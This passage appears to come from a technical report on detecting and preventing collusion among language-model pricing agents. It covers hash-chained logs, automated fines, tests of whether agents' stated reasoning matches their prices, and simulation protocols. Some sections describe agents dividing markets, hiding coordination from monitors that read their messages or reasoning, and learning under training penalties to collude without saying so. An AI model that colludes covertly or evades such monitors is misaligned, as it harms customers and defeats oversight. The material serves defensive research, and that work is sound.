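where $H$ is the hash function and $e_t$ is entry number $t$. If the firm later changes a price in entry 40, then $h_{40}$ changes and so does every hash after it. The firm could recalculate them all, so it also has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If it sends one to an auditor every midnight, it can still rewrite today's entries, but the auditor would notice a change to yesterday's.

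Hashing can't show that an entry was true when the firm wrote it, or that the firm logged everything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each firm also sign its records with a cryptographic key, but notes that a signature only commits the firm to its version of events and doesn't prove an action took place. A separate copy held by the platform that carried the messages would be a better check for omissions.

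### What agent protocols record

Shared protocols that let agents from different firms communicate would be a convenient place to keep such a log. A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open standard that lets agents exchange messages and files without access to each other's internals. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 doesn't describe what an agent calls inside its own process, so the protocol doesn't cover a pricing agent's inputs and reasons.

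A2A's guidance for businesses leaves logging to ordinary monitoring tools. It recommends but does not require that agents take part in distributed tracing, which links the records of one request across several systems. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that adds a structured log of the steps an agent takes. *The Observer Pattern*, a technical guide, lists ways to copy the traffic between agents, such as running a program beside each agent to capture its web requests. Whoever deploys the agents has to set this up.

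The payment protocol AP2 keeps a stronger record, but only of transactions. It aims to give each one a cryptographic audit trail that the parties can't later disown. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two linked, signed mandates, one for what the customer is buying and one for the payment, each with a receipt. The parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. If two drinks sellers agreed to charge $3.00, AP2 would document their sales at $3.00 but not the agreement. A designer using either protocol would still have to add a log of pricing decisions.

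### Fining agents that divide a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps a log, watches the market and imposes penalties automatically. They tested it in a repeated Cournot market with two firms and two products. In each round, a language model chose how much of each product its firm would make, up to 100 units in total. The price of a product was $100-Q/2$, where $Q$ is the two firms' combined output of it. One firm could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. The firms couldn't exchange messages, but they saw the last 30 rounds and kept notes.

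Competing firms would each make more of the product that costs them less to produce and some of the other. To collude, each firm can stop making the product that costs it more and leave that market to its rival. Lin and co-authors had earlier found that language models divided the market this way without being told to.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three configurations paired two copies of the same model, and three paired different models. Each configuration ran 15 times per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition. One condition had no rules. Another added a written "constitution" to the prompt, which banned coordination, market division and output restriction, and warned that the firm's decisions might be monitored. The third used the full institution.

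The institution starts from a public rule graph, a file that lists the statuses a firm can have, the permitted moves between them and the penalties. A component called the Oracle, an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, turns market results into cases. It looks for sudden changes in the same direction, unusually similar output, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. The Controller applies the penalties and can make only the status changes that the rule graph permits. It writes each case, the evidence and the change of status to an append-only log. Two SHA-256 hashes identify the exact rule file in force, so any later claim that different rules applied can be checked.

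Suppose each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Both products sell for $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round, compared with $1,444 under competition (calculated from the demand formula). The penalties would then build up as follows:

- The Oracle sees that each product has only one seller and opens a case under the rule that firms must choose quantities independently.
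- The Controller moves the firm from Active to Warning and logs the case. The firm's next prompt contains a notice that it is under review. It pays nothing yet.
- If the division continues, the firm's status becomes Fined and it loses 35% of its profit for the round, or $630. Further violations raise the rate to 75% ($1,350) and then 100% ($1,800).
- If the coordination persists, the Controller can suspend the firm, for example for five rounds, during which it must produce nothing.
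- Two consecutive rounds of improved market structure earn the firm a credit, which it can spend to lower its fine by one step. It can also work its way back to Active.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that the sanctions deter collusion if $pS\ge\Delta\pi$, where $p$ is the probability of a sanction, $S$ is its expected cost and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. Here, dividing the market earns an extra $356 a round. To cancel that gain, a 35% fine must be imposed in at least 56% of rounds, and a 100% fine in at least 20%.

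Fines were fairly rare. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in the 90 runs, or fewer than five fines per run for the two firms together. One published notice, from round 25, shows a firm on the 100% rate that was last fined in round 11. The agents may therefore have responded more to the threat of fines, or to the notices, than to the money they lost.

The Controller suspended firms only 12 times and refused another 244 requests because the coordination hadn't lasted long enough. This caution was sensible because suspending one of two firms creates a monopoly. The remaining firm would maximise its profit by charging $72.50 for its cheaper product and $77.50 for the other, compared with about $63.33 for both under competition (calculated from the demand formula and the capacity limit).

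### What changed, and which part changed it

The main outcome was a collusion tier from 0 to 4. It combines two measures, each relative to its competitive level. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's outputs divided by their mean. A run counts as severe (tier 4) if, for example, specialisation is more than 150% above the competitive level.

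| | No rules | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Runs in tier 2 (moderate) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Runs in tier 3 (strong) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Runs in tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |

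The institution lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had a less consistent effect, as the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. With each configuration counted as one observation, the reduction under the institution has a p-value of 0.031, the lowest the test can produce with six observations.

It's harder to tell which part of the institution was responsible, because the rules, notices, fines and log were all introduced together. The log probably had little effect by itself, since the agents learned of its contents only through the notices. The notices may have had a large effect. Every round, they gave each firm its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover, including "Diversify across commodities". The constitution banned market division but included no feedback on whether a firm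 was doing it and no advice on what to do instead. Running the same notices without fines, and the fines without notices, would show how much each achieved alone. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the fines, the credits and how long fine levels lasted while choosing the final design, but they don't report how those variants performed.

A bigger problem is that the Oracle checks for concentration and specialisation, the same measures that determine the tier. The experiment therefore shows that firms mostly stopped doing what they were fined for, which doesn't necessarily mean they charged less. The main results don't include prices. The next table compares four ways the firms could produce, with prices, profits and tiers calculated from the formulas.

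| What the firms do | Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 46.7 and 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| Divide the market and restrict output | 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Divide the market but overproduce | 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| Both make 18% less of everything | 38.2 and 21.8 | $70.00 | $1,582 | 0 |

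Lin and co-authors often observed something close to the third pattern, which counts as severe collusion even though customers pay less than they would under competition. In the fourth, the firms raise the price as much as they would in a perfect market division but score zero. The Oracle might detect both firms cutting output in the same round, but after that their shares and specialisation would look exactly as they would under competition.

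Average total profit per run was 16% lower under the institution than with no rules, but fines were deducted from profit, so the drop doesn't by itself show less overcharging. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also report a "profit excess" of 26.63 without rules and 22.13 with the institution. Those numbers match the profit from a whole run divided by the competitive profit from a single round, minus one, so they don't measure overcharging either.

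Their results are good evidence that automatic enforcement with regular feedback can stop language models from dividing a market, and that a written ban is much less reliable. It is still unknown whether customers would pay less. A designer who wants lower prices should make enforcement take price into account, as the expected-damages penalty does, which requires estimating a competitive benchmark.

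### Reading the agent's reasons

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it chooses a price, so a monitor could check it for plans to collude. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined whether this reasoning matches what agents do. They ran nine models in the standard two-firm market for 300 rounds at a time, and eight of them in a three-firm version.

Their measure of structural faithfulness compares two sets of causal links. Another language model extracts the links an agent claims, such as its rival's price affecting its own. Statistical tests then look for links in the market data, mainly by checking whether past values of one variable help to predict another. The score is

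$$C=\frac{3J+2\phi+1}{6}$$

where $J$ is the number of links found in both sets divided by the number found in either, and $\phi$ is the proportion of shared links that run in the same direction. Suppose each set has four links, three of which are shared, and two of those run in the same direction. Then $J$ is 0.6, $\phi$ is 0.67 and the score is about 0.69. Lee and Park describe rescaling the score to start at 0, but six of the nine published scores match the formula above, whose minimum is 0.17.

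Their other measure, intent faithfulness, compares the agent's stated attitude with its prices. A word search classifies the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral. A price counts as competitive if it is clearly below the rival's last price, cooperative if clearly above, and neutral otherwise. The intent gap is 0 if reasoning and prices fall into the three categories in the same proportions, and 1 if they share no category.

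| Model | Profit-based index, two firms | Profit-based index, three firms | Structural score, two firms | Intent gap, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The two-firm indices look too high because Lee and Park's appendix gives profit per firm as 0.183 under competition and 0.316 under monopoly, when the correct figures for this market are about 0.223 and 0.337. If they used the appendix figures throughout, the corrected indices would be about 0.79 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku 4.5. One of their averages is above 1, which two firms can't achieve with the correct benchmarks. The three-firm benchmarks look about right.

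Even with this correction, GPT-5 had the most accurate reasoning by the structural measure and still charged more than competing firms would. An agent that follows its rival's price upwards and explains that it is doing so would pass a check for accuracy, because its reasoning about the high price is accurate.

Across the nine models, there was no clear relationship between structural score and profits, so these results don't establish unfaithful reasoning as a warning sign, even though Sonnet 4.5 had a low score and the highest profits. Its low score may also be a side effect of successful collusion. In a representative three-firm run, Sonnet's agents reached a price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. When prices hardly move, statistical tests are unlikely to find the links that an agent describes, even if its description is faithful.

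The intent measure has a similar weakness. If two firms both charge 1.92 in every round, their prices count as neutral because they match. The measure also compares totals for the whole run, so an agent could announce cooperation in one round and cooperate in another without increasing the gap. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reporting its intentions accurately.

Lee and Park seem right to conclude that monitoring agents' reasoning can't be the only safeguard. Their title makes the stronger claim that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. But they didn't test a monitor that reads for plans to keep prices up, and they accept that a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning. Such a monitor would have caught the vending agent that described its plan as "technically collusion". It would also raise false alarms, for example about some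 of Garra's agents, which wrote of coordinating at what was actually the competitive price.

Reid and colleagues warn that agents can also hide coordination from a monitor that reads their messages, and recommend watching for unusual price patterns across the whole marketplace as well. The agents' reasoning can help an investigator decide which patterns to examine and which questions to ask, but it shouldn't be grounds for clearing a firm whose prices look wrong.

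### Training an agent on the monitor's signal

Reid and colleagues warn against using a monitor's alarms as a training penalty for explicit collusion, because an agent penalised for discussing collusion openly has a reason to find another way to coordinate.

Suppose that, in the standard market, the trainer subtracts 0.15 from the agent's profit whenever its reasoning mentions keeping prices high. An agent that charges the monopoly price and writes about it gets 0.187, less than the 0.223 it would get by competing. But an agent that colludes without mentioning it keeps the full 0.337. If such an agent appears during training, training will favour it, and the monitor will miss its collusion. The firm would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the problem was solved.

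*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) makes the same argument about adding a second language model to grade agents during training. As long as the bad behaviour still earns a high reward, the agent is under pressure to do it more subtly, and Anderson adds that this pressure can arise without anyone intending it. Choosing between prompts carries the same risk, because the most profitable prompt that triggers no alarm may lead to collusion the monitor can't detect.

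The risk depends on what the signal measures. A penalty on price is harder to escape because, if the benchmark is right, the agent can avoid it only by lowering its price. A penalty on words does not reduce the profit from collusion. The institution's signal falls between the two. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that future agents could train to maximise profit after the institution's penalties. In their market, that reward would favour two firms that each made 18% less of every product, since they would earn about 10% more than firms that competed and could avoid most of the Oracle's signals.

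A designer can reduce the problem by training on one signal and monitoring a different one. If the agent's reward penalizes high prices, the designer should not use its messages or reasoning to reward or select it. Anderson also recommends that the monitor be a different model from the agents, preferably from a different family, so they are less likely to fail together.

An authority must also decide how much to tell the agents. *Institutional AI* publishes all its rules so that firms can see the consequences they face, but Reid and colleagues, writing about automatic limits on the use of shared resources, would keep the trigger points secret to stop agents gaming them. For pricing, the authority could publish the duties and penalties but keep the exact thresholds private. It could publish a hash of the thresholds at the start and reveal them when it brings a case. The accused firm could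 then check that the authority hadn't changed them since.

### Cost, trade secrets and split records

Reviewing logs costs more than storing them. A program like the Oracle can check prices and quantities with little computation, but a language model that reads every agent's reasoning may cost about as much to run as the agents themselves. A retailer that reprices 10,000 products every hour makes 240,000 decisions a day. At Lee and Park's limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per decision, its agents could produce up to about 250 million tokens of reasoning a day, which is also far more than staff could review.

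Sampling makes log review manageable if evidence of collusion appears often enough. A monitor that reads a random 1% of entries has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of 100 entries that discuss a price agreement, and a 95% chance if there are 300. It would almost certainly miss a single decisive email. The monitor should therefore read every message between rivals, of which there should be few, and sample the rest, more heavily in the days around a price rise.

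A complete log also contains information useful to competitors, including costs, private discounts and the prompt. To limit disclosure, a firm can give the auditor a daily hash and disclose only the entries relevant to an investigation. If the hash is public, the firm has to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing. Otherwise, when prices move in steps of 5 cents, a rival could hash every plausible price until one matched. Reid and colleagues also describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a claim, such as having enough money for a purchase, without revealing the underlying figure.

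When two firms are involved, neither has the whole record. One seller's log might include a message at 14:02 proposing a price of $3.00, while its rival's log has no such entry. An investigator couldn't tell whether the message had failed to arrive or the rival had left it out. Reid and colleagues propose a shared system for identifying agents, records signed by each firm, and a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed. If every message had a reference number and both firms had to log its hash, an investigator could spot the missing entry.

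Colluding firms would both want to leave their messages out of their logs, so the platform should carry all messages between rivals and log them itself. It should put only the hashes in the common log and send the full text to the auditor, so that sellers can't use the log to monitor one another.

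## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Monitoring finds problems only after customers have started paying the prices. A designer can look for many of them earlier in a simulated market, where they can calculate the competitive price from a formula and repeat any run with one thing changed. Each step below depends on the one before it.

| Step | What the designer does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
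| 1. Benchmarks | Computes the competitive and monopoly prices for this exact market, and checks that the agent prices well when it sells alone | The benchmarks belong to a different market, or the agent prices badly even without a rival |
| 2. Baseline | Runs the agents with no safeguard | Prices don't stay clearly above the competitive level, so a safeguard has nothing to prevent |
| 3. Safeguards | Adds each safeguard alone, then combines them, and also tries a harmless change | Prices fall by less than a margin chosen in advance, or fall well below the competitive level, or the harmless change works just as well |
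| 4. Variation | Changes the opponents, number of firms, costs, prompt wording and random seed, one at a time | High prices return in any market the firm could plausibly face |
| 5. Forced price cut | Lowers one agent's price for a round, and compares this with no change and with a price rise | The other agent cuts its price by more than a one-round best response, and the first agent loses by having cut |
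| 6. Updates | Repeats steps 2 to 5 when the model, prompt or data format changes | The result moves by more than repeated runs of the old version did |

The harmless change in step 3 could be paraphrasing the prompt or, for a learning agent, using a copy from another training run. If only one firm adopts a safeguard, its agent differs from its rival's, and that mismatch alone may lower prices.

### A baseline that colludes

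Any safeguard will look effective if the agents would have competed without it. Garra's agents with prompt P2 priced below the competitive level even without a remedy, so those runs couldn't show whether a remedy prevents collusion.

The way a firm connects a language model to the market can have the same effect. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language models sell identical products. Agents that chose one price per round from a raw history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents read a summary of their own profits every 25 rounds and replied with a probability for each possible price. Against copies of themselves, their prices moved towards the competitive price, so almost any safeguard would have passed a test on them. But in some markets where agents with different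 interfaces competed, one agent held a high price, the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

A test can also mistake slow learning for collusion. In the same study, markets of simple bandit learners needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. A designer who stopped the test after 10,000 rounds would see high prices that would have fallen with more time.

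### What disrupted coordination

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan, tested several kinds of variation in the standard market. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They saw up to 100 past rounds but not the demand formula. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. In the step 1 check, done before the main runs, an agent selling alone found a price within 1% of the best one.

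Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 consecutive rounds. The index values below use benchmarks calculated from the demand formula for the actual number of sellers.

| Market | Average price | Price-based index |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.801 | 0.73 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.472 | 0.00 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.619 | 0.32 |
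| Only one agent sees its rival's past prices | 1.576 | 0.23 |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | 1.506 (lower price) | 0.07 |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.583 (lower price) | 0.24 |
| 32-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.775 | 0.67 |
| Three patient agents | 2.000 | 1.00 |
| Four patient agents | 1.632 | 0.42 |
| Five patient agents | 1.514 (lowest price) | 0.26 |

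Giving the agents different time horizons cut the index by more than half, but giving them models of different sizes barely changed it. The larger model held a steady price and the smaller one gradually learned to follow, though this took more than twice as long as with two models of equal size.

The pairs with a Q-learner and the five-seller markets never met the 5% rule. For these, the table gives the lowest price in the final round, which understates the average.

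The published result for five sellers understates how far their prices were above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues report a price 3% above that level, but they used the two-seller benchmark of 1.47. The competitive price with five sellers is about 1.31, so even the lowest-priced seller charged 15% more than that. The 5% rule also becomes stricter as sellers join, because it compares one pair of prices when there are two sellers and ten pairs when there are five. Moving from two sellers to five stopped stable coordination but didn't make prices competitive. With three sellers, prices reached the monopoly level.

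Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.312, well above the monopoly price of 1.925. Replacing one with a short-sighted agent lowered the average to 1.999. Customers paid less, but if both sellers had charged the average price in each condition, the profit-based index would have risen from about 0.14 to 0.97, giving the firms almost the whole monopoly profit.

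### Why opponents matter

Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But the Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner and, like Calvano's agents, might have coordinated badly with any unfamiliar agent. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, pairing frozen Q-learners with new partners cut the price-based index from 0.669 to 0.134. Pairing the Q-learner with an unfamiliar Q-learner would show how much of the disruption came from mixing algorithms.

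Tests should include both agents that trained together and agents that trained separately, because the first can exaggerate the risk of collusion and the second can hide it. A safeguard could also seem to work merely because the designer measured the baseline on agents that trained together, then tested the safeguard on agents that hadn't.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) found that learned collusion usually overfits to the training partner, but that restricting what the agents observe can make it carry over to new partners. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes one such design, in which each agent observed only its own last price. A designer who hides rivals' prices as a safeguard should therefore take particular care to test agents against opponents they didn't train with.

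### Four vendors in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Jun Yeong Lee, Pusan National University, October 2026) mixes models from different providers. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds without exchanging messages. Each used the cheapest model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. All received the same shortened version of prompt P1 and a history of 20 rounds. Lee ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times and measured the last 50 rounds of each run. In this market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

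| Sellers | Profit-based index | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
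| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A designer needs more than one index, as the GPT row shows. In 14 of the 20 runs, the sellers had drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost most of their customers, who were on average worse off than under a monopoly. Yet the profit-based score is negative, which on its own would suggest fierce competition.

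Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that chance could easily explain. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped adjusting them, so a market with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. Two Gemini sellers raised a DeepSeek market from 0.24 to 0.73. In the main test, none of the seven mixing effects remained significant after Lee's correction for multiple comparisons, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single effect.

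The sellers that set the high price didn't gain the most from it. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, Gemini charged 1.85 and had a profit-based score of 0.59, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and scored 0.87. A test should judge a safeguard by prices across the market, because an agent that never leads a price rise could still profit greatly from one.

### How far the two studies conflict

According to both studies, using different models does not by itself protect against collusion. Keppo and colleagues still suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm, whereas in Lee's markets using a different model sometimes raised prices. These results could both hold, because Keppo and colleagues base their suggestion on pairing a language model with a Q-learner, while Lee tested only language models.

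Keppo's and Lee's results are also fairly consistent for markets with four sellers. If Keppo's four agents all charged their average price of 1.632, they would score about 0.57 on the profit-based index, between the scores of Lee's DeepSeek and Claude markets.

The most important design difference is probably what each study varied. Keppo's agents differed in what they aimed for or could see, which directly affects whether a high price is worth defending. Lee's agents had the same goal and information but differed in habits such as their opening price. The studies also differed in reasoning settings, length of history and stopping rule. Lee ran every market for the full 200 rounds because a pilot had shown that stopping early would miss late price changes, and more of them for some models than for others. Repeating Lee's Gemini and Claude market with one short-sighted seller would test whether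 a difference in horizons still matters when the baseline is that collusive.

That market is good for testing a safeguard because 19 of its 20 runs ended near the monopoly profit. The market with one seller of each model is poor for this purpose, since half its runs ended near the competitive level without a safeguard. The designer should also start some runs with a history of competitive prices. If prices then stay low, the high prices in the baseline may result more from the opening price than from any ability to coordinate.

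### How many runs are enough

Two sets of runs will differ somewhat even if the safeguard does nothing. With $n$ runs per condition and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, an observed difference reaches the usual 5% significance level if it is at least

$$t\,s\,\sqrt{2/n}$$

where $t$ is about 2.18 for seven runs per condition and falls towards 1.96 as runs accumulate. The gaps and significance tests that Garra published imply that $s$ was about 0.44 on the price-based index, assuming a similar spread under both prompts. The table uses that figure.

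| Runs per condition | Smallest observed difference that counts as significant | True difference that a test would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

With seven runs, a safeguard has to lower the index by 0.51, about half the gap between competition and monopoly, before its effect can be distinguished from chance. Under prompt P1, Garra's warning lowered the index by 0.33 and the expected-damages penalty lowered it by 0.49, so both fall short of that threshold. The remedies may well work, but with this much variation between runs, it would take about 35 runs per condition to detect a true effect of 0.3 reliably.

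The spread varies a lot between set-ups, so the designer needs pilot runs to estimate it. It was about 0.06 for the two patient agents in the fragility study, where even ten runs give a precise average. In Lee's single-model markets, measured on the profit-based index, it was about 0.19 for Claude and 0.65 for GPT. Seven runs per condition could therefore detect a difference as small as 0.22 in the Claude market, but the difference would have to be at least 0.75 in the GPT market.

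Longer runs cannot replace additional runs, because each round mostly repeats the last once a market settles. If an analyst treated the final 50 rounds of seven runs as 350 separate observations, the threshold would appear to fall from 0.51 to about 0.07, and the analyst would often mistake chance variation for a successful safeguard.

Runs of the same test can also end very differently, which an average doesn't show. Five of Lee's 20 DeepSeek runs ended near the monopoly profit and ten near the competitive one. If a quarter of runs collude this strongly, there is a 13% chance that a test of seven runs will include none of them. The designer should therefore report every run and count a safeguard as failing if some runs still end near the monopoly profit, even when the average looks fine.

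### Forced cuts and later updates

Because a language model's answers vary, step 5 needs repeated trials from one saved point in the run. After round 30, Lee's Gemini sellers lowered their price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time. If sellers responded to a forced cut at the same rate, about 8% of ten-trial tests would show no response.

Passing this step doesn't make up for high prices in step 3. Gemini and Claude rarely responded to being undercut once the market had settled, yet their markets were among the most collusive.

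To tell whether an update changed the test results, a firm needs to know how much they vary without one. Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days. Ten of the eleven compositions showed no significant change, but the index for two Gemini and two GPT sellers rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Lee can't rule out that a provider changed a model overnight. The rise could also be due to chance, since eleven comparisons have roughly an 11% chance of producing at least one difference this unlikely. A firm that rents its model should repeat a fixed set of test runs on a schedule, because the provider may not announce every change.

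### Moving to a real market

A simulated test could understate or overstate the risk of collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that simple simulations probably understate it, because real markets have stable rivals and predictable seasons that help firms coordinate. That may be true of some markets, but real firms also differ in costs, patience and data, and Keppo's results suggest that such differences can make coordination harder.

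Real demand is also unknown, and several demand models will usually fit a firm's past sales about equally well. The safeguard should work in all of them. If it works only when customers switch as readily as the designer's preferred model assumes, it has failed step 4.

An auditor may be able to look for signs of collusion without a demand model, price history or benchmark. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) proposes asking frozen agents what they would charge in every situation, then drawing an arrow from each situation to the next. Two features of the resulting map correlated strongly with the profit-based index: how many arrows lead straight into the final price or cycle, and how often one situation lies on the shortest route between others. However, the tests used Q-learners, and a language model that reads 100 rounds of prices has far too many possible situations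 to map in full.

Rivals also change. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) examines trained agents with a limited number of rounds to adapt to opponents whose strategies and costs may be new to them. Collusion fell substantially when costs differed and firms chose their strategies rationally, although earlier studies with matching algorithms had found that it survived cost differences. A designer should therefore measure the baseline with equal costs before varying them, because a drop in collusion caused by unequal costs could otherwise be credited to the safeguard.

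The last test has to take place in the real market. A retailer could introduce the safeguard in a random half of its towns and compare price changes there with those in the other half. Randomising by town is safer than by product, because a rival's agent may respond to a cut on one product by repricing another in the same shop. The comparison shows whether the safeguard lowered prices against the firm's current rivals, but not whether the new prices are competitive. The retailer also needs to repeat the test when a major rival changes its software, which it may notice only from the rival's prices.

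## Who has reason to adopt these designs

If a firm's agent can keep prices high, an effective safeguard may lower the firm's profit and benefit its customers. In the standard two-firm market, competitive profit is about a third below monopoly profit.

The loss is smaller if the agent is bad at colluding. Frick's soft actor-critic agents scored about 0.3 on the profit-based index, so competing instead would cost their owners about 13% of profit. Some firms might even gain from a regret penalty if their agents charged high prices that any rival could undercut, as Frick's PPO agents did.

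Fines give firms less reason to adopt these designs than the maximum penalty suggests. According to *AI and collusion* (2026), published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business that breaks competition law can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover. Yet in the standard market, charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one brings a firm extra profit worth about 16% of its turnover (calculated from the demand formula). Even if the firm were certain to pay the maximum fine, it would lose only the extra profit from about seven months of full collusion. A firm that also sells many other products has more turnover at risk, and individuals can be disqualified as directors or convicted of a crime. But these penalties don't deter tacit collusion where it is legal.

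Restricting agents' messages is easier to justify to a finance director than constraining their objectives, because the firm loses little legitimate business and avoids the conduct most likely to lead to prosecution.

### When only one firm adopts

The outcome for a firm that adopts a constraint alone depends on what the constraint makes its agent do. The table shows three possibilities in the standard market, calculated from the demand formula, assuming that the rival knows the rule and holds the price that is most profitable for itself.

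| Adopter's rule | Rival's best price | Adopter's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge the competitive price, 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Charge the best one-round response to the rival's last price | 1.64 | 0.295 | 0.237 |
| Stay at the monopoly price, 1.925, whatever the rival does | 1.66 | 0.201 | 0.412 |

Under the first rule, the rival can't exploit the adopter, but both firms lose the chance to collude. Only the third rule leaves the adopter worse off than it would be under ordinary competition. CURB's penalty doesn't force an agent to stay in that position for long, because the agent may still lower its price in every round, as long as it doesn't price differently after a rival's cut.

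Under the second rule, the adopter never punishes anyone, yet a patient rival gains by holding its price at 1.64, because the adopter will follow it up to about 1.55. Both firms earn more than they would under competition, and the adopter earns more than the firm leading the price rise. So a firm could do well by adopting this rule alone, but customers would still overpay.

The published CURB runs don't test any of this. The nearest evidence in the earlier experiments comes from the fragility study, where pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered prices. However, a short-sighted agent is only a rough stand-in for a constrained one. A direct test would put a CURB-trained agent against an ordinary Q-learner that keeps learning, and report each firm's profit separately.

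Pricing-software vendors have the same problem as their clients. A vendor that constrains its product makes it less attractive to clients who hope for high margins, unless competing vendors do the same.

### Display rules on a platform

An online marketplace can avoid the problem of the lone adopter because its rules apply to every seller at once. Although it can't easily change a seller's agent, it can change how much the agent earns from a price cut. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two ways to do this. The simpler one, price-directed prominence, shows customers only the cheapest sellers.

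If the sellers compete, this rule drives prices down to cost. Customers have less choice but are still better off, as long as the platform shows more than about 37% of the products. If the sellers collude successfully despite the rule, customers are worse off. In the standard market, showing only one of the two products lowers the collusive price from 1.925 to 1.80, but consumer surplus (what customers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid) falls by about 11% because they have half as many products to choose from.

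Patient sellers can keep colluding under this rule. Suppose two sellers charge the same price and the platform picks one at random to display, so each earns half the available profit on average. A seller that slightly undercuts the other earns all the profit for one round, then nothing once a price war starts. Undercutting is therefore profitable only if the discount factor is below 0.5, and software that reprices every hour has a discount factor far above that.

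The second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, protects a seller after it has cut its price. The seller on display keeps its place in the next round unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.30 in the standard market, collusion unravels as follows:

- Two sellers charge 1.80 and share the display slot, earning about 0.276 each per round on average.
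- One of them shaves its price, takes the slot and earns about 0.55 in that round.
- It then drops to 1.30. Its rival won't go below the unit cost of 1, so it can't undercut by more than 0.30.
- The first seller keeps the slot permanently and earns about 0.283 per round, slightly more than it earned by colluding.

Since the seller gains both immediately and later, making it more patient doesn't restore the collusion.

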